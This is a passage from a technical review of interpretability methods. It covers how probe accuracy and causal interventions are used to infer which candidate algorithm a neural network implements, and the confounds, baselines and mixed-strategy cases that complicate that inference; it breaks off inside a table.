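| Gain in R² from adding the hidden state to the other variable | 0.19 | 0 |
| Increase in unexplained variance when the variable is left out | 0.19 | 0 |

All three corrections reduce B's score to 0, but they also leave A with a small advantage. If ρ were 0.99, that advantage would be only 0.02, which a little noise could hide.

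Shen and colleagues caution that the reversed method can also make a set of features appear more important simply because the set has more dimensions. The method can't determine which variables the network itself works with, because predicting the hidden state from A and B gives exactly the same fit as predicting it from A + B and A − B. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for concluding from a good fit that the network uses the particular features the researcher chose.

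### Resampling the inputs

Researchers who can generate their own inputs can more simply choose ones that remove the correlation. In arithmetic, for example, they can control how often each expression shape and operator occurs. If the dataset is fixed, researchers can oversample the rare inputs on which the two algorithms diverge.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly two concepts can be correlated before probes for them get worse. They generated 382,459 sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and repeated some of them to create a chosen correlation between, for example, positive sentiment and science. They fitted linear probes to the hidden states of two language models. Probe quality was steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and fell beyond that. When two concepts always occur together, no method can separate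 them without further assumptions, though in theory even a couple of exceptions are enough to make separation possible.

This suggests that researchers should aim for a correlation below 0.5 in the inputs used to fit the probes, although the threshold may differ for other networks and variables. Resampling also can't remove a correlation that the network itself learned from, so the classifiers that use color would still use it, however carefully a researcher chose the pictures for a probe. Nor does resampling help when a probe can compute the target from other stored quantities, such as x+y from x and y.

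### Targets that drift slowly

Two unrelated variables can also appear related if both change slowly. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed how much this can mislead researchers looking for an algorithm's variables in the brain.

Many neuroscientists believed that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent "action values", meaning the reward an animal expects from each action it could take. A common learning algorithm computes these values from experience. After action i brings a reward R (1 or 0), the algorithm changes that action's value Qᵢ to Qᵢ + α(R − Qᵢ) and leaves the other values alone. Researchers ran the algorithm on an animal's choices and rewards to compute two action values, and counted a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing was significantly related to exactly one of them. By this test, 10% to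 40% of striatal neurons qualified, depending on the study's threshold.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that chose between two actions in four blocks of trials, with different chances of reward in each block. They first applied the test to simulated neurons that really followed one of the values, and 42% passed. They then applied it to neurons that had no connection to the task:

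| Neurons compared with unrelated action values | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons with randomly drifting activity | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anesthetized rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats | 43% |

About 10% should have passed by chance. Real action-value neurons and randomly drifting ones passed equally often, so passing the test was no evidence that a neuron was one rather than the other.

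The test went wrong because it treated every trial as independent evidence. If two unrelated series each change so slowly that neighboring values correlate at 0.95, then by a standard approximation 200 trials provide only about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. Longer recordings don't solve the problem. When the researchers doubled the number of blocks, just as many unrelated neurons passed.

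A permutation test compared each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions. A neuron counted only if the relationship was stronger for its own session than for nearly all the others. In simulations, 29% of the action-value neurons passed, while the share of drifting neurons that passed fell to the chance level of about 10%. In recordings from the basal ganglia of rats that were actually learning such a task, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

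They also found the usual problem of correlated targets. An animal could learn which action to prefer without computing any action values, by directly adjusting its probability of choosing each action. Among simulated neurons that represented only this probability, the test classified 38% as action-value neurons. The probability is related to both action values, in opposite directions, but noisy firing often left only one of the two relationships significant, and the test then treated the other as absent.

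The researchers looked for variables that would separate the two hypotheses. A neuron that follows a single action value should be related to both the sum and the difference of the two action values. Choice probability depends only on the difference, which is uncorrelated with the sum when both values vary equally. When the researchers required a neuron to be related to both the sum and the difference, and mixed the reward chances randomly from trial to trial to prevent drift, 32% of action-value neurons passed, compared with 5% of choice-probability neurons. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 6, compared with 1.1 for the original test.

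Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion about the brain in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. In their experiments, the blocks followed a similar pattern in every session, so the values from other sessions were correlated with the original ones, which may have made the permutation test too strict. When they instead compared each neuron with artificial activity that drifted just as slowly, they found significant numbers of action-value neurons in seven of eight rat brain regions. Even the stricter test found significant numbers in several regions, including parts of the striatum. So the neuroscientists' belief may well be right, although the original test couldn't have shown it.

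Drift is a smaller problem in the arithmetic study, because the 5,000 test expressions are separate sequences. It matters more for a network that processes one long sequence, such as an agent playing a long game, especially if the probe's training and test data come from the same sequence. Researchers can avoid this by testing the probe on whole sequences left out of its training data. They can also adapt the permutation test by pairing the hidden states from one sequence with the targets from another of the same length, refitting the probe, and checking how much the score falls.

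## Are the two scores comparable, and do they reflect the network or the probe?

Even when the rival algorithms' variables are uncorrelated, one may be easier to predict than the other for reasons unrelated to the network's algorithm. In the arithmetic study, the probes got the cumulative mode right 93% of the time on nine-number expressions and predicted the running total with r = 0.95. These scores don't show which variable the network tracks better, because one is an accuracy and the other is a correlation.

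### Correcting for the baseline

The same decoding accuracy can mean different things for different targets. Random guessing gets 50% when the target has two equally common values and about 2% when it has 45. Some targets can also be read almost directly from the input, such as the recursive result when it equals the latest number.

The usual correction measures how much of the possible improvement over a baseline the probe achieves:

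gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

| | Score | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A's variable | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Algorithm B's variable | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A has the higher raw score, but the probe for B closed three quarters of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, while the probe for A closed only half. If the scores are R² values, this fraction is the share of the baseline's squared error that the probe removes by using the hidden states. The fraction has no such simple meaning if the scores are correlations.

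When the baseline is high, a small change in the score causes a large change in the gain. If A's true score were 0.96 instead of 0.95, its gain would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, whereas the same increase in B's score would raise its gain by only about 0.01. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calls the baseline a floor, the best reachable score a ceiling, and the distance between them headroom. The ceiling for an algorithm's variables is normally 1, because the algorithm gives an exact value for every input.

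### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What a score well above it rules out |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the most common value, or the mean | The target is easy because it hardly varies |
| A probe on the raw inputs | The target was readable before the network did anything |
| A probe on an untrained network | The network's design makes the target readable without any learning |
| A probe trained on shuffled labels | The fitting or scoring procedure inflates the score |

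The raw-input probe should receive all the input that the hidden state could depend on. For a recurrent network, that means all the words so far, not just the latest one.

An untrained recurrent network still mixes each word with its neighbors. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which probes on randomly initialized LSTMs identified words' parts of speech quite accurately. Zhang and Bowman attributed this to the hidden states preserving the identity of the surrounding words, from which a probe could learn the parts of speech.

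Shuffling the labels is the weakest of these controls. If a researcher shuffles the target's values across all examples, a probe can't learn anything that generalizes to unseen inputs, so even a very large probe should score at chance. A higher score suggests a mistake, such as using test scores to pick the best of many probes.

A more informative control shuffles the modes only among hidden states at the same position. The cumulative mode is always plus at the first word of an expression and takes both values later, so a probe could get part of its score just by detecting the position. This control shows how large that part is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed, which is more likely at earlier positions. All 50 probes in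 the paper's main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

### Control tasks

A probe that beats all these baselines may still have learned to compute the target on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn this way by giving each distinct word a random part of speech. The label stays the same wherever the word appears, so "run" might always count as an adjective. What a probe memorizes from these labels also helps on unseen sentences, which isn't true of fully shuffled labels. Hewitt and Liang call the real score minus the control score the probe's selectivity.

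They tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones. Most of its extra capacity therefore went into memorizing words. Dropout, a common way of restraining a probe by randomly switching off units during training, didn't help.

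Measuring selectivity also changed how the layers compared. The linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer, barely above its 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied on word identity in the untrained network and on something closer to grammar in ELMo.

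Control tasks don't carry over directly to a comparison between two algorithms. Suppose both algorithms' variables are numbers, a researcher uses the same linear probe for both, and each control task gives every word a random number. Because changing the scale of a target doesn't change R², the control score will be about the same for both variables, and subtracting it won't change which variable scores higher. A control task can help the researcher choose a suitable probe, but it can't show that one target was easier than the other, which requires baselines.

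The control score doesn't depend on the probe alone, either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that hidden states can contain information that also helps predict random tags. They usually reveal which word is present, and the word determines its random tag.

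### Counting the effort as well as the score

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the target. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. A label to which a probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits to send, so good predictions make the message shorter. In the version that is easiest to run:

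1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for a target with K classes.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the next block of labels.
4. They repeat this with larger and larger blocks until Bob has every label.

A probe that has to memorize thousands of words predicts badly at first, so it gives a longer message than a probe that finds a simple rule after a few examples, even if both end up equally accurate.

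Accuracy and message length can give opposite rankings. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context enters, a large probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, but sending the real tags took 173 kilobits and sending the random ones took 302. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's layers also changed with the probe's random seed. The first contextual layer scored 97.48% to the second's 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% to 97.48% with another. The first layer's message was clearly shorter with every seed.

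A different version of the method counts the probe's weights directly in the message length. Voita and Titov report that the two versions agree, and they mostly do. An exception is the task of deciding which phrases refer to the same thing. On ELMo's second layer, the version that counts the weights gave a longer message for the trained network than for a randomly initialized one (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the block-by-block version gave a shorter one (55 kilobits against 65).

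Raw message lengths for two algorithms' variables aren't comparable either. Without a probe, a target with two values takes 1 bit per word to encode, while one with 45 values takes about 5.5. It is fairer to divide each length by the length obtained from the raw inputs alone. For a running total, the researcher must also sort the numbers into classes or have the probe predict a probability distribution over them.

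### The case against limiting the probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. On their account, probing estimates mutual information, which is how much the hidden states reduce uncertainty about the target. A probe can't reveal more information than the hidden states contain, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and the hidden states encoding it. They also asked why selectivity should penalize memorization, since people who know a language have memorized much of it.

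They then drew a conclusion that counts against probing altogether. Hidden states can't contain more information about the target than the inputs do, and they contain exactly as much if different inputs always produce different hidden states.

An unlimited probe could decode both algorithms' variables perfectly from any network that keeps its inputs distinct, even an untrained one, because those variables are functions of the input. Both algorithms would then always get the same score. The comparison can therefore only be about which variable is easier to read out, and that requires a limit on the probe.

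Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the goal of measuring all the information present. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. They propose measuring only the information that a particular family of probes can use. Choosing linear probes then amounts to a hypothesis about how the network stores the variable.

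Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between the network and the probe with a short derivation. A probe's average loss can be written as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the target T before seeing anything, I(T; R) is the information about it in the hidden states R, and KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. The loss can be low because the hidden states are informative or because the probe has learned the task well, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

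Zhu and Rudzicz also derived that control tasks have nearly the same error as the control Pimentel and colleagues proposed, which randomizes the hidden states instead of the labels. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria correlated at only 0.09 to 0.16. They count this as high agreement because accuracy and loss, which they used for comparison, agreed about as weakly.

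Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that ease of extraction was reasonable to study, but they didn't know of a good way to define it. In *Pareto Probing*, some of the same researchers (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) later rejected both extremes. If only the simplest probes count, a representation that records only which word is present appears to encode more grammar than BERT, a far more capable language model. They recommend plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, which can be measured by how well the probe memorizes shuffled labels in its training data.

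Comparing scores across probe sizes is probably the best practice for rival algorithms too. If A's variable scores higher at every probe size until both scores approach 1, the conclusion doesn't depend on a choice of probe. If the curves cross, the researcher needs a reason to prefer one size, such as the linear output layer in the arithmetic study.

### Variables that the network didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a high score shows that a variable was useful for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answers. A second set had the same number of examples without this restriction. They then fitted probes on separate sentences, where guessing would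 get 50%. For an LSTM that averages its hidden states, the results were:

| Probe target | Target couldn't help in training | Matched ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Singular or plural subject | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Singular or plural object | 75.5% | 76.1% |

(Each row uses its own restricted training set.)

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier system had learned from a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the tense score of a network trained on all the data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. Again, the score was almost the same whether tense could help in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

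They also built an artificial task of classifying whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this irrelevant information.

These results are a stronger reason for caution about some variables than others. Tense and the letter "c" are present in the input, so a network can retain them without any particular processing, but a running total has to be computed. In Chrupała and Alishahi's control, the value of an expression was almost impossible to decode from an untrained network, so computed variables aren't always decodable without training.

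A matched control for the arithmetic study would be to train GRUs on the same expressions but with a different task, such as outputting the largest number. If a probe could decode the running total equally well from these networks, a high score would not be evidence that the original network had learned the cumulative algorithm.

### Variables that the probe misses

A probe can also score poorly on a variable that the network computes and uses, which violates the fourth premise of the inference. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line.

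*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT that was trained only on lists of Othello moves and learned to make legal moves without seeing a board. The researchers fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear ones worked well. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the nonlinear probes were 64 separate two-layer networks, one for each square. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this left open the possibility that the probes, rather than the GPT, had computed the board.

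*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the GPT labels discs by whose they are. When the researchers asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), linear probes worked too. A reanalysis of the original network in *How High Is 0.6?* gives these accuracies:

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
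|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Other work supports this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that linear probes reach 62% to 75% accuracy with the color labels and 99% with the relative labels. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), accuracy with the relative labels rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and linear probes succeeded even on a network with a single layer.

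Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's color is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. The failure occurs because no fixed weight for m works, as with the changing signs in a running total. Each player is about to move roughly half the time, so the best weight is close to 0.

*How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The linear color probe had a gain of −0.30 over this baseline, which puts the baseline at about 80%, above the probe's 74.5%. So the probe's score gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The nonlinear color probe had a gain of roughly 0.45 by the same calculation, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" had a gain of 0.92.

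A researcher who used only linear probes and color labels to compare full board tracking with a shortcut that ignores flips would have reached the wrong conclusion. Fitting separate probes for the two players' turns would have revealed the problem. Whenever black is about to move, "mine" and "black" are the same label, so a linear probe fitted only on those positions should succeed. In the arithmetic study, one could similarly fit separate probes for hidden states in plus mode and in minus mode, as long as both algorithms' variables get the same extra freedom.

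Relabeling doesn't always help. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to do division with remainders modulo 97, using a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The transformer got about 95% of the answers right, but a linear probe on its hidden states got about 20%. The hidden states must contain the answer in a form the network can use, because the output layer computes it from them. With some random seeds, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

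GRUs can use nonlinear formats too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites work in which GRUs stored the position of a word in concentric layers instead of along a straight line. The low score for the recursive result in the arithmetic study might therefore partly reflect the format in which the GRU stores it. Fitting a small nonlinear probe for that result on both the trained GRU and an untrained one would help test this.

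### Calibrating on networks that run a known algorithm

Researchers can test the probes on networks whose algorithm they already know, instead of trying to correct for every bias separately. For transformers, they can sometimes compile an algorithm directly into the weights. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, does this for programs in a small specialized language. For recurrent networks, they can add an extra output and train the network until that output reliably reports the algorithm's intermediate variables after every word.

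The calibration then works like this:

1. Make several networks that run A and several that run B, as similar as possible in size and design to the network under study.
2. Check with interventions that each one really runs its algorithm.
3. Fit the same probes on the same inputs, and record A's score minus B's score for each network.
4. Compare these gaps with the gap in the network under study.

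In the arithmetic study, the gap between the cumulative and recursive scores was 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43. This would be strong evidence for the cumulative algorithm if GRUs known to run it had gaps between 0.35 and 0.60, and GRUs known to run the recursive one had gaps between −0.50 and −0.10. The evidence would be much weaker if some recursive GRUs also reached 0.40. If no GRU with 15 units could learn the recursive algorithm even with the extra training signal, that would also count against the recursive algorithm.

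Networks whose algorithm is known can be misleadingly easy to probe. A compiled transformer typically keeps each variable in its own part of the hidden state, while in a trained one the variables may overlap. Squeezing the compiled hidden states into fewer dimensions or adding noise would make the test more realistic. Rotating them wouldn't, because an unrestricted linear probe fits the rotated version equally well. Training a network to report its variables through a linear output has a similar drawback, because it forces the variables into a form that a linear probe can read. Tests on such networks can't measure how often a probe would miss a variable stored in another format.

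### Counting sequences and networks, not time steps

The 5,000 test expressions in the arithmetic study have 33 words each, which gives 165,000 hidden states. They don't provide 165,000 independent pieces of evidence, because a probe tends to make similar errors on neighboring hidden states. If a sequence has m steps and the errors within it have an average correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is approximately

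number of steps / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 33 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 17, so the sample is equivalent to about 9,700 independent steps. An error bar that treats all 165,000 steps as independent would be about four times too narrow.

The simplest solution is to resample whole expressions. The researcher draws 5,000 expressions from the test set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes both algorithms' scores and the gap between them. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a confidence interval. Using the same expressions for both scores matters because an unusually hard sample can lower both without changing the gap.

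This interval applies only to one trained network. Hupkes and colleagues probed only the best of their 20 GRUs, so even a narrow interval wouldn't describe the other 19. To draw a conclusion about GRUs trained on this task, a researcher has to treat each network as one observation. Refitting the probe with different seeds makes each network's score more reliable, but it doesn't add observations.

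Suppose five networks have gaps of 0.43, 0.38, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.41. The mean is 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.56, so on average the gap favors A. But the mean hides the fourth network, which may well be running something else. Saurez and colleagues saw this kind of difference between runs of the same transformer, so researchers should report every network's gap, not just the mean. Even if the gap favored the cumulative algorithm in all 20 GRUs, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

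## What if the network follows an algorithm only partly, or mixes several?

Inferring the algorithm from decoding accuracy assumes that the network runs one of the candidate algorithms, and the same one on every input. Trained networks often fit this description only roughly. For example, the running total decoded from the arithmetic GRU changed at every word, while the algorithm's total changes only at numbers. A network can depart from the description in several ways, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which.

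### Four kinds of imperfect fit

Let A be an intermediate variable of one algorithm and B the matching variable of its rival. A network can depart from the first algorithm in at least four ways:

- Noise: the hidden state holds A on every input, plus an error that has nothing to do with B.
- Missing variables: the network computes some of the algorithm's variables and not others. A network that tracks how a list has been shuffled might compute only whether the number of swaps is odd or even.
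- Blending: the hidden state holds a weighted average, such as 0.7A + 0.3B, on every input.
- Switching: the hidden state holds A on some inputs and B on others.

A network implements an algorithm only partly when some of the algorithm's variables are noisy or missing, and it mixes algorithms when it blends them or switches between them. It could also store A and B separately. Linear probes would then decode both perfectly, and the researcher would at least know from the tie that decoding accuracy can't show which algorithm the network follows.

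### How one score hides them

Rescale A and B so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.5. Suppose also that the hidden state contains only one relevant number, h. The best linear probe then reaches

R² = cov(h, target)² / var(h)

where cov is the covariance, the average product of the two quantities when both have mean 0.

For the blend h = 0.7A + 0.3B:

- cov(h, A) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85
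- cov(h, B) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65
- var(h) = 0.7² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.79

The R² is therefore 0.85² / 0.79 = 0.91 for A and 0.65² / 0.79 = 0.53 for B.

Now suppose h equals A on a random 70% of inputs and B on the other 30%. The covariances stay at 0.85 and 0.65 because they average over the same 70/30 split. But h now has variance 1, as A and B do, so the R² falls to 0.85² = 0.72 for A and 0.65² = 0.42 for B.

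For any share w of A and any correlation ρ, the R² for A is

- blending: (w + (1 − w)ρ)² / (1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − ρ))
- switching: (w + (1 − w)ρ)²

and swapping w with 1 − w gives the R² for B.

A scores clearly higher in both cases, so a researcher looking only at the ranking would conclude that the network runs A's algorithm. The researcher can't identify the mixture from the sizes of the scores either. Adding noise with variance 0.21 to the blend raises var(h) from 0.79 to 1, and both scores then match those of the switching network exactly.

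| What the hidden state holds | R² for A | R² for B |
|---|---|---|
| A plus noise | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.7A + 0.3B | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.7A + 0.3B plus noise | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| A on 70% of inputs, B on 30% | 0.72 | 0.42 |

B's score helps identify pure noise. If the hidden state holds only a noisy version of A, B's R² is ρ² times A's, or a quarter of A's here. B's score of 0.42 is well above that, so the hidden state must contain something about B that A doesn't explain.

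Averaging scores across variables can also hide a missing variable. If an algorithm has two variables, an average R² of 0.72 could mean that both are moderately decodable, or that the network computes one exactly (R² = 1) and the other is decodable only through its correlation with the first (R² = 0.44). Reporting each variable's score separately avoids this problem.

### Scores by input type, and the shape of the errors

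Switching networks usually switch for a reason. Suppose the network uses A on one type of input, which makes up 70% of the data, and B on the other type. If the researcher keeps the same two probes but scores them on each type separately, the tie with the noisy blend disappears:

| | A, common type | B, common type | A, rare type | B, rare type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy blend | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
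| Switching | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

This only works if the researcher guesses correctly what triggers the switch. Splitting the inputs by an irrelevant feature would give 0.72 and 0.42 in both halves. The correlation between A and B may also differ between input types, as it does between left- and right-branching expressions. B's score will then vary even if the network never computes B.

The errors on individual inputs can reveal a switch without such a guess. The researcher first fits a probe on inputs where A and B are equal, because a blending network and a switching network both hold that shared value there. This puts the probe on the right scale. On diverging inputs, the researcher then calculates how far the decoded value lies along the way from A to B:

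position = (decoded value − A) / (B − A)

After the word "3" in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the cumulative algorithm holds 6 and the recursive algorithm holds −1. Call these positions 0 and 1. A noisy cumulative network gives decoded values around 6, so its positions scatter around 0. A network that blends the two algorithms 70/30 gives 3.9, at position 0.3. A network that switches between them in the same proportion matches the cumulative value on some expressions and the recursive value on others, so its positions form two clusters, at 0 and 1. The average position is 0.3 for both the blend and the switch, so the researcher has to look at the whole distribution to tell them apart.

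Noise spreads out the positions, but less on inputs where A and B are far apart, because the formula divides the noise by B − A. In the noisy blend above, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.46, so on inputs where A and B differ by 3, the positions center on 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The method assumes that the network stores its value the same way whether or not A and B agree.

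### Three numbers and seven candidates

Pîslar and colleagues met this problem in the GPT-2 small network that they had trained to add three numbers. They wrote down seven candidate models, each with a single intermediate variable P:

| What P holds | What the candidate describes |
|---|---|
| x, y or z (three candidates) | The network has not yet added that number to the others |
| x+y, y+z or x+z (three candidates) | The network has added one pair, and the third number is still separate |
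| x+y+z | The network has the full sum |

For each candidate and each of the 12 layers, they searched the hidden states for a part that behaves like P. This part is a set of directions chosen so that replacing the hidden state's values along them with values from another input changes the answer as the candidate predicts. Results were stable across 64, 128 and 256 directions. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such replacements after which the network gives the predicted answer.

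Up to layer 4, the researchers could replace x, y or z individually, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could replace only the full sum. In between, the scores changed gradually. The candidates for x+y and for z fitted better than the rest, but neither fitted fully.

Left-first addition predicts that pair. If the hidden state holds x+y and z, an experimenter can replace either of them, but can no longer replace x or y alone. The score for x+y would be weak evidence without the other scores, because a hidden state that stores x and y separately also lets an experimenter replace both at once, which has the same effect as replacing their sum.

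The candidate for x+y+z had perfect IIA in every layer, including those where the network had not added anything. If the replaced part contains all the network's information about the three numbers, the network will give the other input's answer, however it computes it. Pîslar and colleagues call this candidate the trivial model, because it is always right and leaves the network a black box.

A candidate algorithm that passes 70% of its interventions might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading description of something else.

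### Assigning inputs to candidates

They use a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own candidate algorithm. On any input, the assigned candidate's variable takes a value and the other variables stay empty. For instance, a combined model might use left-first addition when x is at most 3, right-first addition when x is from 4 to 6, and the trivial model when x is above 6.

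The researchers didn't choose the groups by hand. Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each candidate, take every pair of inputs and run the intervention in both directions, so that each input once supplies the replacement value and once receives it.
2. Give the pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two interventions succeed. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs.
3. Rank the inputs by how well they score with all the others. Add them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold.
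4. Assign the largest group found to its candidate, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
5. Give any inputs left over to the trivial model.

In an example with eight inputs, a candidate's average score over all 28 pairs of inputs is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.4, the procedure keeps a group of five inputs, whose pairs average 0.45, and leaves the other three unexplained.

The threshold sets the faithfulness of the combined model, meaning its IIA on the inputs it explains. Its strength is the share of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial model. Raising faithfulness tends to lower strength. If every input goes to the trivial model, faithfulness is perfect but strength is zero. Strength is highest when every input goes to left-first addition, but many interventions in the middle layers then fail. A researcher should therefore report strength at several levels of faithfulness,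 since a single IIA shows only one point in this trade-off.

At layer 7 of the adding network, combined models explained more inputs than any single candidate at thresholds between 0.9 and 1. The combination of all the candidates explained the most. At a threshold of 0.8, combining them made no difference.

### The Boolean task

Pîslar and colleagues repeated this with logic. They trained GPT-2 small on expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", where X and Y are each true or false, the connective is "and" or "or", and a "not" can appear in any of three places. This gives 64 possible inputs. One natural method evaluates the bracket first, then applies the outer "not". Another uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, so that "not (X and Y)" becomes "(not X) or (not Y)".

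At layer 10, with perfect faithfulness, single candidates covered about half of the inputs or less. Combining the candidate for X after its own "not" with either the candidate for X itself or the candidate for whether that "not" is present covered 75%. The best reported combination, which covered 88%, paired the candidate for whether X has its own "not" with the De Morgan candidate for X after both its own "not" and the outer one.

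Some of this gain would appear even if the failures had no pattern. Suppose each pair of the 64 inputs passes with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A greedy search like this one would then find a group of about 20 inputs (31%) for one candidate and 37 (58%) for two, because the search runs again with the second candidate on the inputs left over from the first. The reported figures are higher, but the comparison depends on the assumed 0.9. Placing the failures at random and rerunning the search would give a proper baseline. This problem affects the adding task much less, because the same search on 1,000 inputs would find only about 45 (4.5%) for one candidate.

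Explaining the network's strategy also requires a rule that determines which inputs belong to a group. Without one, "the network uses x+y on these 400 inputs" is just a list.

### Finding the rule behind the failures

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such a rule. They trained GPT-2 small to judge statements of the form "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true half the time, and tested whether one place in layer 7 holds the final answer. The IIA was about 0.78, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that this place holds a noisy version of the right variable.

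Grouping the inputs by which replacements succeeded showed that "P and Q" was false for nearly all the inputs in the main group. On those inputs the answer is the same as R, so this part of the hidden state can appear to represent the answer when it represents only R.

If this explanation is right and the place holds only R, a replacement always gives the predicted answer when the two inputs agree on whether "P and Q" is true, and half the time when they disagree. "P and Q" is true for a quarter of inputs, so two random inputs agree 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 0.625 + 0.375 / 2 = 0.81, which is close to the measured value and leaves very little for noise to explain.

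Li and colleagues then trained a classifier that successfully predicted which group an unseen input would fall into from only the truth values of P, Q and R, which confirms that the split follows a rule. They added "P and Q" to the candidate as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and found that an earlier place fitted this new variable only partly. The inputs on which it failed pointed to P as the next missing variable. The original 0.78 was therefore a case of missing variables, which the pattern of failures helped identify.

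### Language models that mix three methods

Larger language models also mix strategies. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models answer questions such as "What does Tim love?" after reading a list of who loves what. Earlier work suggested that a model identifies the position of Tim's entry, say fourth, and then retrieves the item in that position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional method and considered two others. In the lexical method, the model would look for the entry that contains the name "Tim". In the reflexive method, it would carry a direct pointer to the answer.

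All three give the same answer on any ordinary question, so the researchers built pairs of inputs on which they come apart after an intervention:

| | List | Question |
|---|---|---|
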